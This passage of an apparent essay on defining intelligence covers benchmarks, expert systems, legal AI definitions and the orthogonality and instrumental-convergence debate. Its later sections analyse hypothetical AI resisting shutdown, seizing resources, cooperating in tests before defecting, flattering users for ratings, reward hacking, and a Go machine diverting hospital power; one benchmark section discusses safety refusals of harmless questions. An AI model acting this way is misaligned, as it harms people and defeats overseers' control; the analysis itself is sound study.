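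Chen finds the same difficulty when people and machines compete for a reward. An experiment that uses marshmallows as the prize gives a misleading result for a child who dislikes them. In a puzzle game, a program may aim only for a high score while a person gives up some points to enjoy the game more, so comparing their scores isn't a fair way to compare their intelligence.

Ma and Narayanan, whose definition requires motivation, take nearly the opposite view. They regard problem solving and planning as motivated applications of reasoning. On their account, the guessing child was not solving the problems at all, even badly. That is a sensible description of the first week, but we still need a way to say that the child could have solved them.

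### Measuring capacity without goals

One response is to define intelligence without mentioning goals. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure called intelligence density:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs that a system S can produce in response to different inputs. Outputs are independent, roughly, if knowing one doesn't help predict another. C(S) is the length of a full description of the system, including its program and stored data. The measure is high for a system that has a short description but can do many different things.

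For example, a table of all products of two single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. Extending the table lowers the density, because each new answer takes up more storage. The school method needs the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying, or 800 bits in all, and it works for numbers of any length. For two numbers of n digits, log₂ N is about 6.6n, so the density is 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers, whether or not anyone wants the products. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its density keeps growing in this way as the subject gets larger.

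Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that the measure captures "the computational capacity that enables goal-achievement". This fits the case of the bored child, whose capacity didn't change when the treats arrived. A stranger consequence is that a program that multiplies correctly and then adds 1 to every answer has almost the same density as a program that is always right. Choi accepts this, and calls a system that generalises but gives wrong answers poorly calibrated rather than unintelligent. This is also defensible, since a person who gives wrong answers on purpose must usually know the right ones.

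Random noise is a worse problem. The outputs of a truly random source are all independent, so it technically meets the criterion, as Choi concedes. Choi relies on correctness to exclude such sources, but correctness depends on a subject and a standard for right answers, and somebody has to choose both. Whoever chooses them has stated an objective, even if the system being examined has none.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares two ways a machine could behave towards a person. The machine either lets the person achieve any of four goals within three steps, or provides a board of seven switches that are useless for all four. A score that measures the person's influence without reference to goals is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, for the first option and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits for the second. A machine that maximised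 this score would therefore provide the switches. The example concerns how machines affect people's power, not intelligence, but it shows what can go wrong when a measure counts what an agent can do without considering whether any of it matters.

Other definitions also differ in how much they rely on goals. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues that Legg and Hutter's definition is hard to apply to intelligent behaviour with no well-defined goal or reward, and bases its own measure on analogy. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) starts from physics but keeps a criterion of success, such as survival for an animal or an assigned goal for a machine. It calls this dependence on a criterion "unavoidable" and notes that physics alone does not supply one.

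That seems right, but the standard need not be something the agent wants. A better objective-based definition would rate an agent by how well we could expect it to achieve an objective if it were trying to. Legg and Hutter's formula already does this, because it assumes that the agent always tries to collect reward. Under this definition, solving any problem that somebody has stated counts as achieving an objective. In the child's case, the objective is to pass the test, and the 36 correct answers show the child's ability. Without this change, Russell's claim holds for the mathematics of search but not for everything people mean by being good at solving problems.

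## What the choice of definition has changed in research, tests and law

The choice between the two definitions may change nothing in practice, because a problem can be restated as an objective and vice versa. Expert systems offer a good test of this. In the 1980s an industry grew up around one idea of what an intelligent machine should do, and it collapsed before the decade was over.

### Expert systems and the stiff neck

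An expert system was a program for doing a specialist's work, such as diagnosing diseases. By Russell's account, companies saw a market because experts were expensive, hard to find and liable to retire. Engineers interviewed an expert about the steps in their reasoning and wrote those steps as if-then rules for the program to follow. They copied the expert's reasoning because they expected it to produce the right answers, whereas Newell and Simon had copied people's reasoning to learn how people think.

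In medicine the rules ran from symptoms to diseases, partly because medical schools taught diagnosis that way. A symptom seldom settles a diagnosis, so each rule needed a number for how strongly the symptom supported the disease. Russell's example is meningitis. A doctor can say fairly reliably how often meningitis causes a stiff neck, but it is much harder to say how often a stiff neck means meningitis, because that depends on whether there is an epidemic and whether the patient has just been in a car crash.

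Suppose 80 per cent of people with meningitis have a stiff neck, as do 2 per cent of other patients. With M for meningitis and S for a stiff neck, the rules of probability give

P(M | S) = P(S | M) × P(M) / P(S)

| | Patients with meningitis | Chance of a stiff neck, given meningitis | Chance of meningitis, given a stiff neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.4% |
| Epidemic | 1 in 100 | 80% | 29% |

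The probability that someone with the disease has the symptom is the same in both rows, but the number in the expert system's rule changes by a factor of about 70. A program whose rule was exactly right in an ordinary month would be badly wrong in an epidemic.

Chaining rules together made the problem worse, because probability theory doesn't let a program pass certainty from one rule to the next. Designers therefore invented their own arithmetic. One early formula combined two degrees of support, a and b, as a + b(1 − a). Suppose a stiff neck supports a diagnosis of meningitis to degree 0.4 under one rule, and being unable to lower the chin to the chest supports it to the same degree under another. The program combines these into 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64, even though both rules describe the same symptom.

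Rules could also form a loop. If meningitis supports infection to degree 0.5 and infection supports meningitis to degree 0.5, then a belief of 0.4 in meningitis produces 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 of further support for itself. The belief rises to 0.46 after one pass through the loop, with no new evidence, and the next pass raises it again.

Engineers could hide such faults in a small system by adjusting the numbers until the test cases came out right. As companies added rules, they found the systems harder to correct. Russell thinks the main cause of the collapse was that the method was unsound. He also mentions other causes, including that the software needed special computers that didn't work with a company's other machines.

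### What the textbook brought in

The computer scientist Judea Pearl described a better method, the Bayesian network, in a 1988 book. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a table for each effect that gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. The tables are small because most things have few direct causes. A complete list of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ entries, or more than a million. If no fact has more than three direct causes, the network needs at most 20 × 2³ = 160 numbers.

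A program applies the rules of probability to the whole diagram, so it counts the stiff neck once. The car crash adds a second arrow pointing to "stiff neck". If crashes leave half their victims with stiff necks, then in an ordinary month, news of a crash lowers the chance of meningitis from 1 in 250 to less than 1 in 5,000. Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman, then graduate students at Stanford, found that doctors could supply numbers quickly and easily when working from cause to symptom.

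The definition of intelligence matters when someone has to decide what to do with the probabilities a Bayesian network produces. Suppose that treating a patient at once does 1 point of harm, counting side effects and expense, while leaving meningitis untreated does 100. In an ordinary month, the average harm from waiting is 0.004 × 100 = 0.4 points, so the doctor should wait. In the epidemic it is 0.29 × 100 = 29 points, so the doctor should treat. The most likely diagnosis in both cases is something other than meningitis, so a program that only had to name the most likely disease would give the same answer for both patients.

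Russell and Norvig built their 1995 textbook on this second view of the task. An agent that maximises expected utility needs probabilities, which Bayesian networks supply, and utilities, which economists had long studied. If it can treat, wait an hour and look again, it also needs a way to plan a sequence of choices under uncertainty. Specialists in operations research (the mathematics of running organisations efficiently) had one in Markov decision processes. Russell says that most AI researchers had never heard of these processes and that few people taught reinforcement learning. The book presented all of them as parts of a single subject. Russell and Norvig also wrote shared code to run the different methods within the same agent framework, though Russell says they only partly succeeded.

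### Was it the definition or the techniques?

A rival explanation is that the new methods won because they worked better. The dates favour this explanation, since Pearl's book came out six years before the textbook, and Russell says it had already convinced him that probability "worked a lot better than the rule-based approach". In his later history of the field, Russell credits the rise of probability largely to Bayesian networks and doesn't mention the textbook. People also didn't need a new definition to see that an expert system was giving wrong diagnoses. Diagnosis is a stated problem with a right answer, and Bayesian networks do better at it than rule-based systems, so they also come out ahead when intelligence is defined by problem solving.

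Markov decision processes were decades old when the textbook appeared, and utility theory was older still. An AI researcher who thought of planning as finding a guaranteed route to a goal had little use for Markov decision processes. A change in what researchers were trying to build explains the adoption of both in AI better than a technical breakthrough does.

Russell had first discussed writing a textbook with another Berkeley researcher, Robert Wilensky. They gave up because their views of the field were too different for them to agree on what the book should contain. So a textbook on "AI" could have had quite different contents even with the same techniques available. Most of this evidence comes from Russell, who is not a neutral judge of his own book's influence, but he gives the techniques much of the credit.

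Later events also suggest that techniques can advance ahead of a framework. In 2022, Russell thought that within a decade researchers would probably move from relying on deep learning, which trains large neural networks, back towards systems built on logic and probability. In 2026 the strongest systems are language models, which began as predictors of text. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of their recent progress in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning. The definition mainly affected which inventions AI researchers regarded as theirs to use, and probably did little to bring those inventions about.

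### Exams with fixed questions

Anyone who tests a machine also has to decide what counts as success. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) consists of very difficult questions that specialists wrote, each with a definite answer. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. When the exam came out, the best score on the full set was 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with tools.

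An exam like this treats intelligence as the ability to solve stated problems. The examiner chooses the questions, the machine answers them, and the answers have no further effect. This makes scoring easy and lets people compare models that work in different ways. But you can't tell from an exam score whether a machine worked out the answer about the tendons or had read about them, which is why Chollet designed the ARC tests.

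The model that scored 74.2 per cent could use tools, so part of the increase from 8 per cent may come from them. A model that can run searches and calculations chooses actions and uses the results, so the later score measures something closer to an agent's performance than the exam's format suggests.

### Tasks that take a week

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and checks whether they finish them. In a typical long task, an agent has to fix a complicated program in which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems wouldn't count as a long task, because a thousand people could each do one.

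METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. In one simple form, with t for the human time, it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance on a 40-hour task and an 80 per cent chance on a 10-hour one. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which is usually several times less. Success rates also vary widely between tasks near the horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of about an hour and a half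 to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR published the newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January 2026 forecast that this length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, after joining METR, she already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

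The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Few people will spend a week on a test, so in a version of the suite from January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Most of the times in the newest suite are also estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

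Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

This kind of test treats intelligence as successful action. An agent has to notice what its last step did, change its plan and keep going until the work is finished, and it gets no credit for knowledge alone. These tests cover only part of what Russell means by rational action, because most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. In that respect they resemble Newell and Simon's problems, though their solutions are longer.

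METR has added tasks with no such test. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Its staff judged none of these evaluations useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few tasks of this kind to show how fast models are improving at them.

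The gap between AI performance on checkable tasks and on ordinary work may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks at which their models succeed 80 per cent of the time. According to Faisal, the estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's results would give roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

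Some of that difference arises because the tasks are different. METR gives an agent a self-contained task, whereas an employee's request may depend on months of shared work that nobody has explained to the model. But METR also reports that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. If an employee rejects code that passes every test, the tests left out part of the employee's objective.

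### Getting easy questions right every time

A machine can score well on either kind of test and still sometimes fail at very simple tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, set out to measure such failures. They collected mistakes that people had posted on social media, identified the kinds of skill involved, and wrote new questions to test them. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising. The exam has 136 families of four similar questions, 544 in all, and each model answers every question six times.

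Ordinary accuracy is the share of all those answers that are right. The stricter measure is the chance of getting everything right when someone draws four of the six answers to each question in a family at random. If the model got question j right c_j times out of six, a family's score is

C(c₁, 4)/15 × C(c₂, 4)/15 × C(c₃, 4)/15 × C(c₄, 4)/15

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c right answers, and 15 is the number of ways to choose four of all six answers. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and makes one mistake on the fourth. It gets 23 of 24 answers right, or 96 per cent. But C(5, 4) is 5, so its score for the family is 5/15, or 33 per cent.

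| Model | Accuracy on one try | Right every time across a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Astra fails on a small number of questions nearly every time and rarely misses the others. This gives it a better chance of getting 16 answers right in a row than the 70 per cent that its 97.8 per cent accuracy would imply if its mistakes fell at random. Weaker models have more consistent failures and more occasional ones. About 73 per cent of all wrong answers came from misreading pictures. In another 8 per cent, the model answered a familiar riddle or accepted a false premise without noticing the detail that mattered.

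The results don't show that people are more reliable. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on AI's weak points. Even so, people working without tools scored below the best models, getting 90.8 per cent of the starting questions right on a single try. Nobody asked them the same question six times. If their mistakes fell at random, they would get 16 right in a row about 21 per cent of the time.

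Whether intelligence includes consistency depends on the definition. Someone looking for a proof needs only one success and can discard the 15 failed attempts. By that standard, nearly every model in the study is close to perfect, since almost all got at least one answer right in every family. When an agent acts without supervision, each failure does harm, which expected utility takes into account. A system that reads dosage labels correctly 97 times in 100 would be an impressive problem solver, but it would be dangerous in a nurse's job because it would misread three labels in every 100.

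As with the child who guessed at the reasoning test in order to go out and play, a low score on the exam can reflect something other than ability. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer on 1.6 per cent of tries because its provider's safety systems blocked the response, and this lowered its consistency score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count these refusals as failures, since no system should refuse a harmless question about mugs. That is right for a customer choosing a system to rely on, but a researcher who wants to know what the model can do would leave the refusals out.

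### Whose objectives? The legal wording

Lawmakers need a definition to decide which machines their rules cover. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, included one in the AI principles it adopted in 2019. This definition followed the standard model, describing a system that works towards objectives that people give it. On 8 November 2023, the OECD dropped the requirement that the objectives come from people. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported at the time that the European Union was expected to adopt the new wording. The EU did so, with small changes, in Article 3(1) of its 2024 AI Act.

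| Text | Objectives | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Infers from its input how to generate outputs, which now include content |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same, with some degree of autonomy |

The OECD explained that it wanted to reflect a scientific consensus that a system's objectives can be explicit or implicit. They are explicit when a developer programs them directly. They may be implicit when a person specifies only a set of rules, or when the system can learn new objectives. The OECD's example of the first kind of implicit objective is a self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules, which exist to protect lives, although the car doesn't "know" that. Its example of the second is ChatGPT,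 which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text and images, and replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too. It also hoped that governments would settle on one definition, so that a company wouldn't face a different one in each country.

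The two examples of implicit objectives differ in whose objective is meant. Protecting lives is the programmers' objective, which they pursued by writing rules and never put into the car itself. Whatever objective ChatGPT learned is in the system, and its developers may not have chosen it. The danger with the car is that the rules leave out part of what people wanted, as a rule about speed limits might leave out a school. With ChatGPT, the danger is that people may not know what the objective is. The 2019 wording fitted neither case well, which is a good reason to change it, but a regulator applying the term "implicit objectives" still has to work out whose objectives they are.

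Neither wording requires a system to be good at achieving anything, so these are not definitions of intelligence in Russell's sense. A program that plays chess badly still has the objective of winning, so both definitions cover it. The phrase "implicit objectives" also excludes very little on its own, since one could say that a thermostat has the objective of keeping a room warm. Most exclusions therefore depend on the word "infers". The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people, but it includes programs that draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The OECD likewise lists knowledge-based approaches as part of AI. An expert system from 1985 would therefore probably count as AI under both definitions.

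The change matters most for a system that pursues something nobody asked for. Suppose a chatbot has learned to flatter its users because flattered users gave it higher ratings. Under the 2019 wording, its maker could have argued that flattery was not a human-defined objective. That argument would have been weak, because people chose to train the chatbot on those ratings. The newer wording removes that argument, and the preamble to the AI Act expressly allows for a system's objectives to differ from the purpose its provider intended.

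Most of the Act's duties depend on that intended purpose and on how people use the system. Software that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk because employers use it to decide who gets work. This holds whether its objective is to predict managers' ratings or to copy past hiring decisions. The definition lets a regulator treat the software as having objectives without first establishing what they are.

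## Can any objective go with any level of intelligence?

The objective-based definition of intelligence leaves open whether a machine's objectives are worth pursuing, so it gives no reason to expect a very intelligent machine to have good ones. People who don't know a machine's objectives might hope that they are good, because a machine that understood the world better than any philosopher would perhaps see for itself what is worth doing.

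In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can sit anywhere along one axis whatever its position on the other. His examples include an extremely intelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and another whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island.

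### Why the thesis is nearly true by definition

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is close to Legg and Hutter's ability to achieve goals in many environments. This definition makes the thesis hard to deny. In the formula for expected utility, the utility function represents an agent's goal, and the agent's skill is in estimating the probabilities and finding the best action. Someone can replace the utility function without changing the rest. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the same search will find the surest way to lose instead of the surest way to win.

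The words "nearly any" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple machine may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, but not at all about those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning his week around this preference.

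The definition doesn't determine what kinds of machines people can build. Bostrom says only that most combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and he adds that giving a machine a particular goal might be hard in practice. This leaves open whether the methods that produce highly capable machines can produce them with almost any goal, and whether the goal would last as the machine learned more.

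Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds some evidence in reinforcement learning, where designers choose the reward separately from the learning method. Systems trained this way have become very good at pursuing pointless scores. In some video games, they have learned to move in circles forever because doing so collects rewards. Dung acknowledges that games are narrow tasks and that nobody knows whether a machine could learn a wide range of real-world skills from just any reward.

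### Subgoals that different goals share

Even if a machine could have almost any final goal, we could predict some of what it would do, because many final goals call for the same intermediate steps. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in March 2008 with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicts that a powerful enough chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources, unless its designers were very careful. It would resist being turned off because it couldn't play chess while off, even though nobody had programmed it to value its own survival.

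Bostrom calls the general claim instrumental convergence. The table shows how his five shared subgoals apply to Omohundro's robot and gives a circumstance in which each would matter less.

| Subgoal | How it helps the chess robot | When it matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | It can go on playing | An exact copy can play instead |
| Keeping its final goal | A robot that came to prefer draughts would play less chess | Someone offers it a great deal of chess in exchange for changing |
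| Becoming more intelligent | It finds better moves | Reliable expert advice is available |
| Improving technology | Its computers run faster | The research would cost more than it gained |
| Gaining resources | It can run more computers | Equally powerful rivals already control them |

A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove these incentives. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to recheck its count, because every check makes success slightly more certain. As with the robot grasping a cup, it would have a reason to stop only if further attempts carried a penalty.

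Tarsney (2025) formalises the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He represents ignorance about an agent's final goals by drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. He proves that if one option leaves open everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first option.

For example, suppose a machine that stays on can bring about any one of ten outcomes, and turning it off guarantees one of those ten. If no two outcomes have the same utility, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the machine likes the guaranteed outcome best. In that case it doesn't mind being off and decides by tossing a coin. Otherwise it prefers to stay on. The probability that it chooses to stay on is therefore

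9/10 + (1/10 × 1/2) = 95%

With n outcomes, the probability is 1 − 1/(2n), so it rises as the machine becomes able to do more.

This isn't a forecast, since nobody draws a machine's goals at random. Real choices also tend to open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney shows that in many such cases no general notion of power can rank the options. He concludes that the claim contains "an element of truth" but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of gaining almost total power.

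Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows machines would seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A machine with more than one final goal can likewise reject a useful means to one goal because it conflicts with another. Suppose the chess robot could play 1,000 more games by resisting an engineer who is trying to turn it off, but would injure the engineer. If its utility function counts only games, it gains 1,000 by resisting. If the function also subtracts 5,000 for an injury, it would lose 4,000 by resisting, so it lets the engineer turn it off.

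Thorstad is right that a reason to seek power can be outweighed. But the outcome in this example depends entirely on the 5,000, which somebody had to get into the machine. His evidence that this will happen is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model understood the objection, but an answer in conversation is limited evidence of what an agent would do. In the Google training run described earlier, a model's written account of its shortcuts became a poorer guide to the ones it took.

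Together, the two theses imply that designers can't rely on a machine's intelligence to correct a badly chosen objective, or assume that a harmless-sounding objective will lead to harmless behaviour. Good behaviour in tests may not be reassuring either. Bostrom warns that a machine might cooperate while cooperation serves its final goal, then stop once it is powerful enough to pursue that goal better by other means.

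### The charge of equivocation

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the orthogonality thesis is true and that people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine what they call the standard argument that AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction. They reconstruct it as follows:

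1. Superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people in nearly every mental ability, is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise. The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, but at a much higher level. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between premises is invalid even if both premises are true. The table shows what they think happens under each reading.

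| Meaning of "intelligence" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General in 1, instrumental in 2 | True | True | The conclusion doesn't follow |
| General in both | True | False | The argument fails |
| Instrumental in both | Doubtful | True | The argument fails |

They reject premise 2 for general intelligence because people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was a good way to spend a life, and stop. A machine that surpassed people in every mental ability should be able to do the same.

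Müller and Cannon doubt premise 1 for instrumental intelligence because of programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. AlphaGo is no threat to anyone, since it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that electricity, money and people affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to widen its view that far would have general intelligence, and ask why its thinking would stop there. In the usual story, an improved AlphaGo can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, but it never thinks that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They think it is arbitrary to suppose that the machine could have the first thought but not the second.

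Their comparison with an army supports their argument less than it seems to. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, while a general has to keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general's intelligence is broader, but only a subgoal has changed, since the general gives up the battle for the sake of the war. The example would refute the orthogonality thesis only if intelligence alone led the general to conclude that winning the war didn't matter.

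### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any mental ability that would not serve some goal, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as a different kind of thing.

Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a superintelligent machine might keep a bad goal, and thought that human experience counted against all of them. Häggström goes through the list:

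- **It can't reflect on its goals.** He rejects this, since a superintelligent machine can by definition do whatever people can.
- **It can reflect but doesn't.** It would constantly reconsider its subgoals. How often it would reconsider its final goal is an open question, and may depend on its design.
- **It reflects but doesn't change its final goal.** This is the case he defends.
- **It changes its goal but doesn't act on the new one.** He rejects this too, because a machine's goal is by definition whatever it acts to achieve.

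His defence of the third case starts from the fact that a machine comparing two goals needs a standard, and until it has changed its goal, the only standard it has is the current one. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead. With U for its present utility function, it will switch only if

E[U | switch] > E[U | keep the present goal]

Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

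The same rule can also make the paperclip maximiser change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that can read the maximiser's code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser can reconsider its final goal, and it adopts the new one because obeying leads to more paperclips.

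Häggström replies to the list of missing thoughts that "accessible" could mean either that a machine can consider a thought or that it can conclude the thought is true. A superintelligent machine could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad. Whether it would conclude so depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement may be false, and an intelligent machine avoids believing false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "causes more suffering than pleasure", the machine can work out that the statement is true and still have no reason to care.

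He sees one way to defend Müller and Cannon's argument, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It makes three claims, all controversial among philosophers: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows these truths must act on them. If all three hold, most of his reply fails. He also admits that the reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of any kind. He doubts that all three claims hold, but since nobody can be certain either way, he concludes that the possibility that they do lowers the risk without removing it.

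The circularity is more of a problem than Häggström allows. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a brilliant machine couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine which did so had never been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. By this definition, no machine could abandon its final goal through moral reflection, so the answer gives no evidence about which machines people will build. A machine whose goals were vague or conflicting, like most people's, might revise them often. Müller and Cannon's expectation that a machine would reflect is reasonable for such a machine, though they give little reason to think its conclusions would be good for people.

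### A machine that understands ethics but isn't moved by it

Imagine a machine whose only final goal is to win games of Go, but which is also better at moral philosophy than any professor. It calculates that it could win another thousand games by diverting a hospital's electricity to its own computers. When asked whether this would be wrong, it says yes and gives an excellent explanation. The question is whether it would divert the electricity anyway.

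Müller and Cannon think that a machine that can work out how a hospital is relevant to a game of Go can also consider whether the patients matter more than the game. Häggström agrees that it can. But the machine's own standard gives the patients a value of zero and the games a value of a thousand, and Müller and Cannon don't identify any step of reasoning that would replace this standard.

They do consider whether moral insight without moral motivation could repair the standard argument. They reply that supporters of this repair would have to show that such insight is possible and that a machine without motivation would be dangerous. The second demand doesn't apply to this machine, which has plenty of motivation, all of it directed at Go.

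They could also say that the machine isn't generally intelligent, because real understanding of ethics includes caring about it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" for the ability to question a goal and "intelligence" for the ability to pursue one, while conceding that the boundary isn't sharp. Either usage is acceptable, but the choice doesn't make the hospital any safer. The machine's skill at strategy, engineering and persuasion would put it beyond human control, and nothing in the example suggests that it lacks any of these. The premise about control doesn't need "intelligence" to include being moved by moral reasons, so the charge of equivocation fails here.

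The standard argument also doesn't require every goal to be possible. Tarsney uses the orthogonality thesis to claim only that training a machine to be very capable doesn't guarantee good final goals. Müller and Cannon would therefore have to show that reflection reliably leads to good goals, not just that it sometimes changes a machine's goals.

### What depends on moral motivation

The third part of Häggström's Tall Order resembles motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines this as the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily comes with some motivation to act on it. On this view, someone who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong must feel some reluctance to steal. Internalism is weaker than the Tall Order requires, since a machine could feel a slight reluctance to harm the patients and still want the thousand games more.

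Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't help. Internalists don't usually deny that there are amoralists, people who understand morality well in theory but feel no pull to act on it. They say that when an amoralist calls something wrong, this isn't a genuine moral judgment. They would say the same of the Go machine, but the hospital would still lose its electricity, because deciding what counts as a moral judgment doesn't change what causes the machine to act.

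Philosophers disagree widely about these views. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, but only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung adds that believers in objective moral truths are probably less likely than others to be internalists.

Even if the whole Tall Order were true, it wouldn't solve value alignment. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts that a machine that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values "regardless of whether this is what human designers want". People might not like the result. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligent machine might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

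### What experiments could settle

Philosophers may never settle whether knowing right from wrong must motivate every possible mind. But researchers can study the narrower question of whether the training that makes machines broadly capable also limits the goals they end up with.

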